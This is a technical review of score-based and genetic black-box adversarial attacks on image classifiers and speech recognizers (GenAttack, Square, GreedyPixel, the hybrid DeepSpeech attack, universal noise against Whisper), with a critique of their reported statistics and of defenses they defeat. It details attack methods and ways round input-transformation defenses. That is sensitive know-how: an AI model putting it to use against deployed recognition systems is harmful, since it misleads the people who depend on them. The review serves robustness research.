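Square (2019) is still a common baseline for new score-based attacks. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) reports failure rates of 0.3%, 0.0% and 0.0% for Square's untargeted attacks on three ImageNet classifiers, with an average of about 197 queries on the first. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) reports a 99.6% success rate for Square on Inception-v3, with an average of 221 queries and a median of 31. These numbers are not comparable with GenAttack's median of 11,081 queries, because GenAttack had to make the classifier output one particular class out of 1,000.

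The large gap between the median and the average shows that a few hard images account for most of the queries. On the hardest 5% of images, Square needed an average of 2,779 queries. If these images come from the same test, they contribute about 139 of the 221 queries in the overall average. RIBA, the attack introduced in the 2026 paper, used significantly fewer queries on these images. The paper attributes Square's low medians to its carefully chosen starting pattern, which works less well on a vision transformer, a classifier that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Square's median on the vision transformer was 102 queries, about three times as high, although its success rate was 99.9%.

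*Random Logit Scaling* (2026), which proposes a defense, describes Square as succeeding after only a few dozen queries. That fits the median on Inception-v3 but not the average, so a defender who bases a query limit on it would underestimate how many queries many attacks use.

Square's strength depends partly on the kind of change it tries, and other optimizers can use the same changes. The 2025 consensus-based study describes each square by its side length and position, and searches over those numbers with several optimizers, including one that moves a group of ten candidates together. It reports better success rates and query counts with this search space than with the alternative it tried. A genetic algorithm could also breed lists of squares instead of pixel values, so GenAttack's poor results compared with Square do not rule out every population-based attack.

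Square also tends to make large changes, because it searches at the limits of the box. *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025) tested Square on 100 images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and it succeeded on all of them. The paper's own general-purpose optimizer, which uses ten candidates per step, matched that rate on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with much smaller perturbations. On ImageNet, the optimizer's perturbations were also smaller, but it succeeded less often than Square.

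Wang and colleagues describe GreedyPixel as the strongest black-box attack to date. It ranks pixels by the size of their gradients on a substitute model, so it uses more than the target's scores. It takes the pixels in that order and tries all eight combinations of +ε and −ε in the three colour channels, keeping the best one if it lowers the loss. At ε = 4/255 (about 0.016) and with up to 20,000 queries, its untargeted attacks succeeded on all 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using an average of 1,997 queries. MCG, which trains a separate network to generate perturbations, succeeded on 99.5% with an average of 745 queries.

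GreedyPixel worked less well on larger images. On a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, it succeeded on 60.0% of images, compared with 42.2% for the best other attack tested. Each pixel takes eight queries, so 20,000 queries cover only 2,500 of the 50,176 pixels, or 5%. Larger budgets raised the success rate to nearly 100%.

| Query limit | Success rate | Average queries, as published | Average over successes only |
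|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 60.0% | 13,152 | about 8,600 |
| 50,000 | 89.2% | 19,598 | about 15,900 |
| 100,000 | 98.1% | 21,816 | about 20,300 |
| 400,000 | 99.9% | 23,003 | about 22,600 |

The published averages only make sense if Wang and colleagues counted each failure as using the full query limit. If the averages covered only successes, the extra images that succeeded when the limit rose from 50,000 to 100,000 would have needed about 44,000 queries each, but those images had still been failing at 50,000. The last column averages over successes alone, which lowers the figure at the lowest limit by a third. Comparing GreedyPixel's published averages with GenAttack's medians would therefore be misleading, both because the averages include failures and because they are means rather than medians.

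The substitute model contributes less than the design suggests. Replacing its pixel order with a random one lowered the success rate on the same ResNet-50 by only 5.1 points, to 54.9%, so most of what GreedyPixel achieves with the target's scores comes from the pixel-by-pixel search. When the target itself served as the substitute, which amounts to white-box access, the rate was 86.1%.

Wang and colleagues claim that after one pass over the image, no change to a single pixel can lower the loss further. That holds if each pixel affects the loss independently of the others. Otherwise, later changes can make an earlier choice wrong, and the search needs more passes to correct it.

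The claim that GreedyPixel is the strongest attack is hard to assess because the tests omit Square. The tests compare GreedyPixel, at the same bound, with attacks that rely on substitute models or trained generators. Square's average of 197 queries does not resolve the question, since query counts rise steeply as ε falls and 4/255 is a tight bound. Wang and colleagues list two genetic attacks, from 2020 and 2021, as related methods but test neither.

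Sparse attacks, the successors of the one-pixel attack, limit only the number of changed pixels. *Random Logit Scaling* names BruSLe as the state of the art among them. BruSLe tracks which pixels have helped to choose the next ones. In Wang and colleagues' tests, BruSLe could change 50 pixels of an ImageNet image and fooled a ResNet-50 on 98.0% of images with an average of 913 queries. GreedyPixel, with no bound on ε, succeeded on 99.9% with an average of 980.

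## Genetic and hybrid attacks on speech recognizers

*Did you hear that?* (Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava, 2018), a predecessor of GenAttack, evolved noisy copies of a recorded word until a speech classifier labelled one as a different word. Attacks on full speech-to-text systems followed within months. These systems do not choose from a fixed list of labels, so the attacks needed a fitness function that measures how close the system is to outputting a whole phrase.

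### A classifier for ten spoken words

Alzantot and colleagues attacked a small convolutional network for spotting keywords, which reached 90% accuracy on Speech Commands, a collection of 65,000 one-second recordings of single words. They used recordings of ten of these words, including "yes", "no", "stop" and "go".

A recording is a list of samples, here 16-bit numbers between −32,768 and 32,767. The attack adds noise only to the eight lowest bits of some samples, which changes a sample by at most 255. On a scale from 0 to 1, like the one used for pixels, this bound is about 0.004, a thirteenth of the 0.05 that GenAttack used on CIFAR-10. How loud the noise sounds depends on the recording. The noise peaks 32 decibels below the speech in a clip whose loudest sample is 10,000, but only 21 decibels below it in a quieter clip that peaks at 3,000.

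The printed algorithm scores the candidates, draws parents with a softmax, crosses them and mutates the children, much as GenAttack does. But it has no elitism. The mutated children replace the whole population, so the best candidate survives only in altered copies. Even at a mutation rate of 0.1%, a child of a one-second clip (16,000 samples) would have 16 altered samples on average. Alzantot and colleagues describe the mutation probability as very small without giving a number. If it is, losing the best candidate has little effect, because an altered copy scores almost the same as the original.

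They also say only that the fitness depends on the target word's score, and do not mention the logarithm that GenAttack uses. Without the logarithm, selection early in the attack would be almost random, as in Huawei's version of GenAttack, unless the temperature was very low.

In the main experiment, they took 50 recordings of each word and attacked each recording nine times, once for each of the other words. Of these 4,500 attacks, 87% succeeded within the limit of 500 generations. The median time to make an adversarial recording was 37 seconds on one graphics card. Untargeted attacks succeeded every time. The paper does not report the population size, so the number of queries is unknown, and the 37-second median is little guide to how the attack would perform against a remote service that charges for queries or limits their number.

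### Whether audio features rule out gradients

Alzantot and colleagues used a genetic algorithm because they considered the classifier's first step non-differentiable. That step converts the recording into mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a compact description of which frequencies are present at each moment. A non-differentiable conversion would prevent an attacker from computing gradients back to the recording, even with full access to the model.

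The conversion cuts the recording into short frames, takes the Fourier transform of each frame, adds up the energy in bands that approximate how people hear pitch, takes logarithms, and applies a cosine transform. Each of these steps has a derivative, except in special cases such as a band with no energy. In the same month, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the recording, through both the neural network and the frequency conversion. They attacked Mozilla's open-source version of DeepSpeech, a speech-to-text network designed at Baidu. They used 100 recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice collection with ten target phrases each, and every attack succeeded. On average, the loudest point of the noise was 31 decibels below the loudest point of the speech.

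The advantage of the genetic attack is therefore that it needs only the model's scores, not that gradient-free search gets past a barrier that stops gradients. An attacker with only scores cannot compute derivatives through any layer, so it does not matter whether the MFCC computation is differentiable.

### Scoring a whole phrase with the CTC loss

DeepSpeech divides a recording into 50 frames per second. For each frame it outputs a probability for every letter, the space, and a blank symbol, written ε (unrelated to the perturbation bound). The simplest decoder picks the most probable symbol in each frame, merges identical neighbours and then deletes the blanks. For example, "aabεεb" becomes "abεb" and then "abb". Without the blanks, the two b's would merge and the system could never output a double letter.

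Many sequences of frame symbols, called alignments, produce the same phrase. The probability of a phrase is the sum of the probabilities of all its alignments, and the probability of an alignment is the product of its symbols' probabilities:

Pr(phrase) = Σ over alignments π of Π over frames i of yᵢ(πᵢ),

where yᵢ(πᵢ) is the probability that the network gives to symbol πᵢ in frame i. The connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss is −ln Pr(phrase). A recording may have a huge number of alignments, but dynamic programming computes the sum efficiently.

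Take a recording of two frames and an alphabet of two letters, with these invented probabilities:

| Symbol | Frame 1 | Frame 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| ε | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The phrase "a" has three alignments, "aa", "aε" and "εa", with probabilities 0.12, 0.15 and 0.08. They add up to 0.35, so the CTC loss of "a" is 1.05. Greedy decoding, which takes the best symbol in each frame, picks "bε" and outputs "b", although "b" has a total probability of only 0.32. DeepSpeech normally uses beam search, which follows 500 promising alignments at once and is better at finding the most probable phrase.

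The loss is useful as a fitness function because it changes before the transcript does. If the attack raises the probability of "a" in frame 1 to 0.35 and lowers the probability of "b" to 0.45, greedy decoding still gives "b", but the loss for "a" falls from 1.05 to 0.93.

Carlini and Wagner point out that the loss can fall without the transcript getting any closer to the target. If the target is "ABCD" and the system already outputs "ABCX", for example, making the "A" more certain lowers the loss. They designed another loss that ignores letters that are already right, which reduced the average distortion from −31 to −38 decibels. The resulting recordings reliably fooled only greedy decoding. With beam search, the transcript was often closer to the target than to the original phrase but did not match the target exactly.

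### The hybrid attack on DeepSpeech

Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues (2018), in *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems*, attacked DeepSpeech without using its weights or gradients. They start with a genetic algorithm and switch to gradient estimation near the end. Kamsetty, Taori and colleagues, in slides titled *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems*, give a population of 100. All 100 candidates begin as exact copies of the original recording, so crossover has nothing to combine until mutation has made them different. Each generation works as follows:

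1. The attacker submits every candidate and uses the negative of the CTC loss for the target phrase as its fitness. The attack ends if the best candidate decodes exactly to the target.
2. If the best transcript is more than two edits from the target, the ten fittest candidates become the breeding pool. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character.
3. The attack draws two parents from the pool with a softmax and builds a child from about half of each parent's samples.
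4. Each of the child's samples receives random noise with probability p. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until there are 100 children.
5. The attack adjusts p according to how much the best fitness changed.
6. Once the best transcript is within two edits of the target, the attack estimates part of the gradient at the best candidate and moves along it, instead of breeding.

Because the fitness is the logarithm of the target phrase's probability, the softmax makes each candidate's chance of becoming a parent proportional to the probability the model assigns to the phrase given that candidate.

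Taori and colleagues call the ten best candidates the elite, but their printed algorithm copies none of them unchanged. The table compares this algorithm with the printed algorithms of the other two genetic attacks.

| | GenAttack on images | Attack on single words | Hybrid attack on DeepSpeech |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | Random noise on the original | Noise in the low bits of some samples | Exact copies of the original |
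| Fitness | Log odds of the target class | Depends on the target word's score | Negative CTC loss of the target phrase |
| Possible parents | All candidates | All candidates | Ten best of 100 |
| Elitism | Yes | No | No |
| Mutation when progress stalls | Decreases (ImageNet version) | No rule given | Increases |

In one successful attack shown in the slides, the transcript changed from "and you know it" to "hello world". It first shrank to "e now", then went through "a eloed", "elorld" and "heloworld". Kamsetty and colleagues describe this as first making the input similar to silence and then building up the target. "Elorld" is five edits from "hello world" and "heloworld" is two, so by the printed rule the genetic algorithm would have made all but the last two edits.

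### Raising mutation when progress stalls

Taori and colleagues call their rule for p momentum mutation:

new p = α × old p + β / |change in best fitness|.

The paper does not give values for the rule's two constants, α and β. If the best fitness changes by the same amount in every generation, p settles at β / ((1 − α) × |change|). With invented values of α = 0.9 and β = 0.001, this is 0.01 divided by the size of the change.

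| Change in best fitness per generation | Value at which p settles |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.02 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 or less | 1 or more, so every sample mutates |

The formula divides by zero if the best fitness does not change, so a working program has to skip or cap the update. With the same constants, a change of only 0.0001 adds 10 to p, which then takes 22 generations to fall back below 1 even if later updates add nothing. Taori and colleagues say that the moving average makes p smooth and less sensitive to outliers, but it cannot smooth out additions of this size. If small changes are about as common as slightly larger ones, 1/|change| has no finite average.

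Using the absolute value of the change in best fitness is another weakness. The attack has no elitism, so the best fitness can fall from one generation to the next. A large fall lowers p just as a large gain does, even though the fall may mean that mutation has done damage.

GenAttack makes the opposite adjustment on ImageNet, reducing mutation after 100 generations without improvement. The right adjustment depends on why the search has stalled. Mutations should shrink if they are so large that nearly every child loses more inherited progress than it gains. They should grow if they are so small that about half of the children improve on their parent, but by too little to matter. An attacker could tell the two cases apart without extra queries by counting how many children score higher than their parents, but neither attack does this.

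Taori and colleagues argue that rare mutations disappear before they can add up to something useful. They say that momentum mutation converges faster than a constant mutation probability, but do not show a comparison. They also say that it increased exploration at the beginning and reduced it at the end. The formula has this effect only if the fitness changes more per generation as the attack goes on. The changes seem more likely to shrink, because the loss of a very improbable phrase can fall by large amounts at first, while a loss near zero can fall only a little.

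### Noise above 7 kHz

Taori and colleagues filter out the noise's frequencies below 7 kHz to make it harder to hear. The recordings have 16,000 samples per second and so cannot contain frequencies above 8 kHz, which limits the noise to the band between 7 and 8 kHz.

The printed algorithm filters the noise before randomly choosing which samples receive it, and the random choice undoes most of the filtering. (The formula also filters one number at a time, which is meaningless, so the filter must act on the noise for the whole clip.) Keeping each noise value with probability p and setting the rest to zero chops up the waveform and creates new frequencies. On average, a share p of the remaining energy stays in the original band, and the share 1 − p spreads evenly from 0 to 8 kHz. At p = 0.01, 99% of the energy spreads out, and seven eighths of that, or 87% of the total, lies below 7 kHz.

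Crossover has a similar effect if it picks samples at random from the two parents. If each parent's noise were entirely in the 7–8 kHz band and independent of the other's, half of the child's noise energy would spread over all frequencies. In practice, the parents share many ancestors and much of their noise, so the effect would be smaller. Filtering the finished perturbation would keep the noise in the band, but the printed algorithm does not include this step.

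The leaked noise may help the attack. On a common version of the mel scale, which spaces frequencies by perceived pitch, the 7 to 8 kHz band covers only about 5% of the range from 0 to 8 kHz, so noise confined to that band would change few of the features that DeepSpeech processes. Filtering successful adversarial recordings again and resubmitting them would show whether the attack depends on the lower frequencies.

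### The switch to gradient estimation

A five-second recording has 80,000 samples. Measuring how the loss responds to each one would take 80,000 queries, so the attack measures only 100 random samples in each generation. It estimates each derivative from a difference in fitness, as ZOO does, but with one query instead of two, so this step uses about as many queries as a generation of the genetic algorithm.

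Taori and colleagues switch methods because a recording near the target needs only a few changes in the right places, and random mutation across the whole recording is unlikely to find them. But picking the 100 samples at random is also a poor way to find those places, since about 37% of the recording's samples would still be untested after 800 generations, or 80,000 queries.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Query-Efficient Adversarial Attack With Low Perturbation Against End-to-End Speech Recognition Systems*, measured how unevenly the gradient is distributed across a recording's samples. For a two-second recording and three target phrases, only 5% of the samples had a gradient of at least 80% of the maximum, and most had a gradient near zero. If this holds for other recordings, only about five of the 100 random samples in each generation have gradients that large. Most of the noise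 from the genetic phase also falls on samples that barely affect the result, which makes the recording noisier without helping the attack.

Wang and colleagues' own attack, MGSA, uses some of its queries to find the influential samples. It treats the recording as a tree of groups of samples, tests a few samples from the promising groups, and splits those groups further. On DeepSpeech, it succeeded on 98% of recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of read English speech, and on 99% from Common Voice. They report that it used 27% fewer queries than the best earlier methods. They describe the hybrid attack as slow, query-intensive, and ineffective on long recordings and complex target phrases.

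The gradient step also ignores the 7 kHz filter. Changing a single sample adds a tiny click, which contains all frequencies equally.

### What the hybrid attack achieved

Taori and colleagues tested the attack on the first 100 recordings of the Common Voice test set. The target for each was two random words from the 1,000 most common in English. Within 1,000 generations, 22 recordings decoded exactly to their targets, and 35 had done so within 3,000. The standard error of the 35% success rate is about 5 percentage points.

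They do not report the number of queries, and Kamsetty and colleagues list the cost of calls to a commercial service as an open problem. A population of 100 over 3,000 generations implies up to 300,000 queries per recording, or 3.75 per sample for a five-second clip. The hybrid attack's limit is 9 to 14 times as high as GenAttack's medians at ε = 0.05, which were between 0.26 and 0.40 queries per value searched. On ImageNet, the full GenAttack method searched the 27,648 values of its noise grid, not all 268,203 values of the image. The tasks are very different, since GenAttack needed one class out of at most 1,000 and the hybrid attack needed an exact phrase.

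The final transcripts averaged 2.3 edits from the target. Successes count as zero, so the 65 failures must have averaged about 3.5 edits, which is above the threshold for switching to gradient estimation. At least some of the failed attacks must therefore have ended in the genetic phase, so better fine-tuning in the gradient-estimation phase would not have helped them.

Taori and colleagues also report that the transcripts were 89.25% similar to their targets, but they divide the number of edits by the length of the original transcript instead of the target. An average of 2.3 edits and that similarity imply original transcripts of about 21 characters. The targets were two common words, which make about 11 characters with the space, so dividing by the target length would give a similarity of about 79%. Under the published measure, even an empty transcript would score almost 50%.

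The 94.6% correlation between the original and adversarial recordings also makes them seem more alike than they are. If the noise is uncorrelated with the speech, a correlation of r means that the speech has r² / (1 − r²) times the power of the noise. This ratio is 8.5, or 9 decibels, at 94.6%, and 499, or 27 decibels, at the 99.9% that Carlini and Wagner report for their white-box attack. The hybrid attack's noise was thus nearly 60 times as powerful, relative to the speech, as the white-box attack's.

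Taori and colleagues conclude that combining a genetic algorithm with gradient estimation produces better results than either method alone, but they show no separate results for the two methods. Testing the claim would require running each method alone and both together on the same recordings with the same number of queries. Constant mutation and unfiltered noise would need similar comparisons.

The attack also needs more information than its stated scenario provides. Taori and colleagues describe an attacker who can use only a service that returns text, but computing the CTC loss requires the probability of every symbol in every frame. For a five-second clip and a symbol set of 26 letters, a space and a blank, that is 7,000 numbers per query. They also set DeepSpeech to greedy decoding instead of its usual beam search. Their attack minimizes the loss over all alignments, so some of its recordings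 may work with beam search too, but they did not test this. Success with greedy decoding may not carry over, as Carlini and Wagner found with their improved loss.

### Later evolutionary attacks

Some later attacks also use a population but update it differently. *SirenAttack*, by Du, Ji and colleagues, uses particle swarm optimization, which has no crossover, when the model's internals are unavailable. Each candidate, or particle, has a velocity and moves towards the best position it has found and the best the swarm has found. If a run fails to produce the target, its best particle becomes one of the starting points for the next run.

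An attacker wants a wrong transcript and quiet noise. Combining these objectives into a single fitness score requires a weight that sets how much extra noise to accept for a larger transcription error. Khare and colleagues instead treated the objectives separately. Their algorithm looks for a range of compromises in which neither objective can improve without worsening the other. Wang and colleagues say that this attack needs more queries than other methods.

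Ishida and Ono (2020), in *Adjust-free adversarial example generation in speech recognition using evolutionary multi-objective optimization*, applied the same idea to timing. Someone who plays noise over another person's speech cannot start it at exactly the right moment. They therefore tested each candidate with nine different delays of up to half a second either way, and minimized three quantities:

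- the average confidence in the correct word across the delays,
- the standard deviation of that confidence,
- the change in the recording's MFCCs.

The standard deviation matters because an attack can have a low average and still fail at a few delays. Ishida and Ono compared two perturbations for the word "down" that had the same average. The one with the higher standard deviation sometimes failed at delays of 0.2 to 0.4 seconds, while the other worked across the whole range.

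They attacked the same kind of ten-word classifier as Alzantot and colleagues did and compared the two methods. The earlier attack's noise worked when the delay was almost zero but quickly lost its effect with even a small delay. This may be because, in the linear model, noise helps the attack when its ups and downs line up with the signs of the derivatives. At 1 kHz, a shift of half a millisecond, or eight samples, turns every peak into a trough and reverses the effect.

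Ishida and Ono's noise stayed effective at any delay for six of the ten words. An attack counted as successful when confidence in the correct word was below 0.49, so the result is untargeted. They simulated the delays on a computer, without playing any sound through a loudspeaker. If the method scores all 100 candidates at nine delays each in every one of its 2,000 generations, one perturbation takes 1.8 million queries.

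### Wav2Vec 2.0 and Whisper

*Black-Box Universal Adversarial Attack on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Reif, Bonasera and colleagues, 2025) uses a genetic algorithm against Wav2Vec 2.0 and the base model of OpenAI's Whisper, both newer than DeepSpeech. The algorithm evolves a four-second block of noise that the attacker can repeat over any recording. The attack is untargeted and uses only the transcripts, not the scores.

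A transcript gives the attacker more information than an image classifier's label because it can be partly wrong. Reif and colleagues measure the character error rate, which is the number of edits needed to correct the transcript divided by its length. Their fitness function adds up this rate over the training recordings and subtracts a penalty if the noise exceeds a set share of the speech's energy. With ten recordings of 100 characters each, even one wrong character changes the summed error rate.

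The search is also smaller than in the 2018 attacks. The algorithm evolves 6,400 numbers and repeats each one ten times to fill the block's 64,000 samples. It starts with 95% of the values at zero, so the noise comes in short bursts, which Reif and colleagues intended to resemble consonants such as "p" and "t". With 100 candidates, 30 generations and ten training recordings, a run takes at most 30,000 queries, and the attacker can then reuse the noise on any number of new recordings.

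On clean speech, Wav2Vec 2.0 got 7% of words wrong on average. Evolved noise raised this to 12% when the penalty on noise began at 20% of the speech's energy, 31% when it began at 30%, and 51% when it began at 50%. Reif and colleagues also tried random noise and found about the same error rates as on clean speech. But they drew it from the same distribution as the starting population, while evolution can add more and louder bursts up to the penalty threshold. Random bursts as loud as the evolved ones would better test whether the search finds effective patterns or just makes the noise louder.

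They report that noise from a single training recording transferred well to new ones, and that in the best case it caused errors in more than 20% of the words in 93% of recordings. With ten training recordings, the best case was 86%. But the average word error rate was lower with one recording (40%) than with ten (51%). A single recording therefore did better only in the best run, and the result probably depends heavily on which recording the attacker picks.

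Whisper was much harder to attack than Wav2Vec 2.0. Fitness rose slowly over many generations against Whisper, while against Wav2Vec 2.0 it climbed quickly and levelled off. Reif and colleagues give two reasons. Most noise had no effect on Whisper's transcript, so candidates often had the same fitness and could not be ranked. Whisper can also return different transcripts for the same input, so a candidate that scored well in one generation might fail in the next.

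Random variation in scores biases selection toward candidates that scored well by chance. If 100 candidates are equally good and their scores vary randomly with standard deviation σ, the best score will be about 2.5σ above the true value. The algorithm then copies that candidate even though it is no better than the others. Repeating each query several times reduces the error but multiplies the total number of queries.

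Noise evolved on Wav2Vec 2.0, the easier model to attack, caused more errors in Whisper on average than noise evolved on Whisper itself, although a search on Whisper produced the single most damaging result. An attacker may therefore do better by searching on a deterministic model that reacts to small changes, even when the target is a different model.

Making Whisper output a chosen phrase would require a different fitness function. Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications*, distinguish CTC-based recognizers such as DeepSpeech from attention-based ones. Whisper is attention-based. An attention-based recognizer predicts each piece of text from the audio and the text it has already produced, so there are no frame-by-frame alignments to sum over. The attacker would instead feed it the target phrase piece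 by piece and add up the log probabilities it assigns to each next piece. A service that returns only a transcript does not provide those probabilities.

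## Tests against non-differentiable and randomized defenses

Most of the attacks described so far targeted models with only ordinary training. Alzantot and colleagues also ran GenAttack against four defenses for image classifiers. Two of these tests allowed changes three times as large as the others. The last column of the table gives each median query count divided by the median on the undefended network at ε = 0.05, which was 804 queries on CIFAR-10 and 11,081 on ImageNet.

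| Defense | Dataset | ε | Success rate | Median queries | Multiple of undefended median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble adversarial training | ImageNet | 0.05 | 95% | 21,966 | 2.0 |
| Bit-depth reduction | CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 93% | 2,796 | 3.5 |
| Bit-depth reduction | ImageNet | 0.05 | 95% | 16,301 | 1.5 |
| JPEG compression | CIFAR-10 | 0.15 | 88% | 3,541 | 4.4 |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet | 0.15 | 89% | 23,822 | 2.1 |
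| Total variance minimization | CIFAR-10 | 0.15 | 70% | 188,416 | 234 |

Ensemble adversarial training (training on other models' adversarial examples) protects well against transfer attacks. On the same 100 images and target classes as in the undefended test, GenAttack's success rate fell only from 100% to 95%. This defense does not hide the gradient, since Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack succeeded on every image. Resistance to transferred noise therefore gives little protection against a search that queries the model itself. The result is not evidence about non-differentiable defenses, and the adversarially trained networks in the study by Ughi and colleagues were much harder to fool.

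### Rounding and JPEG compression

Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel value to fewer levels. Alzantot and colleagues write that they reduced three bits. If they removed three of the usual eight, 32 levels remain, about 0.032 apart, and a bound of 0.05 lets the attacker move almost any value to a neighbouring level. If they kept only three bits, the eight levels are 0.143 apart. About 70% of the values could still reach another level, and those that did would each move by nearly three times the bound. Either way, rounding erases small changes, but the attacker can still make many large ones.

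JPEG compression splits an image into 8 × 8 pixel blocks, describes each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the amount of each pattern, which removes much of the fine detail. Alzantot and colleagues used a quality setting of 75 and raised the bound to 0.15, or about 38 of the 255 steps between black and white.

The larger bound makes JPEG look weaker than it is. In the linear model, the maximum gain in fitness is proportional to ε, so a given gain is only a third as large a fraction of the maximum at 0.15 as at 0.05. GenAttack still used more queries against JPEG than against the undefended network. A fair comparison would test both networks at the same bound, but Alzantot and colleagues published no undefended result at 0.15.

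ZOO's reported success rate on ImageNet was 8% against bit-depth reduction and 0% against JPEG compression. But it was only 18% on the undefended Inception-v3 and 6% against ensemble adversarial training, which adds no non-differentiable step. Most of ZOO's failures on ImageNet therefore have a cause other than non-differentiability.

### Whether gradient estimation fails against these defenses

Alzantot et al. state that many attacks based on gradient estimation, including ZOO, AutoZOOM and the method of Ilyas et al., cannot be applied directly to a model with a non-differentiable input step. Of these, they ran only ZOO against such models. The claim is nearly right for ZOO, because its two queries are only 0.0002 apart and nearly always round to the same value, as they do with ordinary 256-level rounding. With levels 0.032 apart, the queries round differently less than 1% of the time, and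 when they do, the estimated slope is about 160 times too steep.

The problem is the size of the step used to estimate the gradient, which an attacker can change. Suppose a score is 0 when a pixel value is below 0.50 and 1 when it is above, so its slope at 0.48 is zero. If the attacker adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 and averages the scores, the average is 0.16 at 0.48 and 0.31 at 0.49, so it rises smoothly towards the jump and has a usable slope. The Ilyas method needs only scores, and Alzantot and colleagues themselves describe it as estimating the gradient of an expected loss over a random search distribution, which is this kind of average.

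Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) estimates the whole gradient from two queries, whatever the number of input values (*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, 2019). The attacker draws a random +1 or −1 for each input value, moves all values by a step h in those directions, queries the model, and repeats with the directions reversed. Dividing the score difference by 2h and multiplying by the signs gives a noisy estimate of the gradient. With h = 0.01 and pixels rounded to 32 levels, about 62% of the pixel values would round differently in the two queries, so the scores would almost certainly differ.

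Uesato and colleagues proposed SPSA as an attack in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018), a few months before GenAttack. They tested defenses that contain effectively non-differentiable operations and used SPSA and other strong attacks to reduce the accuracy of every one to near zero. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) recommends SPSA for non-differentiable models. *NATTACK* (2019) learns a probability distribution over perturbations from the scores of random samples, and it defeated 13 defended networks. GenAttack may have been the first score-based attack to beat the transformations that Alzantot and colleagues chose, but beating defenses of this type does not require a genetic algorithm.

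GenAttack also has to take steps large enough to change the rounded values. At the minimum of its ImageNet schedule, a mutation moves a value by less than 0.004 on average. Because the rounding levels are 0.032 apart, only about one in nine of these mutations changes the result.

Researchers now use gradient-free attacks to check claimed defenses. An attacker with the true gradient should do better than one with only scores, so if the score-based attack does better, the gradient is probably misleading. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls this the most important reason to run gradient-free attacks. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) used SPSA to check several classifiers and found a misleading gradient in one of them. It concludes that the others did not have this problem because SPSA was weaker than the gradient-based attack. That inference is less secure,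 because SPSA used only 16 samples per gradient estimate, and a gradient-free attack with too few queries will do worse than even an attack with a poor gradient.

### Binarized networks

A binarized network restricts its weights and internal signals to +1 and −1 to save memory, so it has non-differentiable steps throughout the model, not only at the input. Vemparala and colleagues ran GenAttack on CIFAR-10 with 16 candidates and pixel changes of at most 8/255 (ε ≈ 0.031), and binarized networks resisted it clearly better than uncompressed, distilled and pruned ones.

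For ImageNet, the table shows how often the network still gave the correct label and how often it gave the target label after 200 generations with six candidates, or about 1,000 queries. XNOR and ABC are two ways of binarizing a network.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, ε = 8/255 | Target label, ε = 8/255 | Target label, ε = 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 75.43% | 21.29% | 12.80% | 17.45% |
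| ResNet18 | 69.00% | 16.41% | 14.52% | 22.44% |
| ResNet18, pruned | 67.62% | 12.34% | 12.82% | 20.25% |
| ResNet18, XNOR | 49.10% | 13.06% | 0.64% | 0.78% |
| ResNet18, ABC (1 × 1) | 51.07% | 17.59% | 1.48% | 1.90% |

The binarized networks also lost most of their accuracy. The XNOR network kept 27% of its clean accuracy and the ordinary ResNet18 kept 24%, but GenAttack reached its target class 23 times as often on the ordinary network. The binarized networks' loss of accuracy may come largely from the random noise that starts the search. Testing each network on random noise of the same size would show how much the search added, but Vemparala and colleagues do not report such a test.

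They attribute the resistance of binarized networks to black-box attacks to the coarse weights and signals, and suggest that these networks also rely on smaller regions of an image, which a random search is less likely to hit. Flat stretches in the fitness function may also contribute. If many small changes to the input do not change the signs of the internal signals, several children may get nearly the same score, which gives selection little basis for choosing among them. A gradient-free attack does not need derivatives, but it still needs scores that respond to its mutations.

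The budget of 1,000 queries was also small, a tenth of the median GenAttack needed on ImageNet in the original study. Even the longest runs, of 1,000 generations, used less than half that median. However, doubling the generations from 200 to 400 raised the target rate on the ABC network only from 1.48% to 1.62%, so a lack of queries was probably not the only reason it resisted the attack.

### Total variance minimization

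Total variance minimization drops half of an image's pixels at random and fills the gaps by computing a smooth image that fits the remaining pixels. The classifier then scores this reconstruction. The dropped pixels change with every query, so the same image gets different scores each time.

To cope with this, Alzantot and colleagues queried every candidate 32 times and averaged its fitness. They also replaced the sum over the other classes with the largest of their scores:

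F(x) = average over queries of [ln f(x)ₜ − ln max f(x)ⱼ], with the maximum over all classes j except the target t.

For a single query, this number is positive exactly when the target is the top class, but the sign of the average doesn't show whether the attack usually succeeds. Suppose a candidate's target score is 1.2 times its strongest rival's in two queries and 0.01 times the rival's in a third query. Its average fitness is (0.18 + 0.18 − 4.61) / 3 = −1.41, although the attack succeeds two times out of three. Another candidate whose target score is always below its rival's by a factor of 1.1 never succeeds, but its fitness is −0.10, so selection would favour it over the first. Once some of the 32 queries return the target label, an attacker who wants that label as often as possible could instead use the number of queries that return it as the fitness.

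Alzantot and colleagues report that GenAttack succeeded on 70% of images at ε = 0.15, with a median of 5,888 × 32 queries. They define a query as one evaluation of one image, so the median is 188,416 queries, 234 times the median for the undefended network. If the code scored the elite again in every generation without counting it, as in the ordinary attack, the actual number of evaluations was about 226,000. Both figures exceed the 100,000-query limit they state for all their CIFAR-10 experiments, so they must have raised the limit for this test or counted each group of 32 evaluations as one query toward it.

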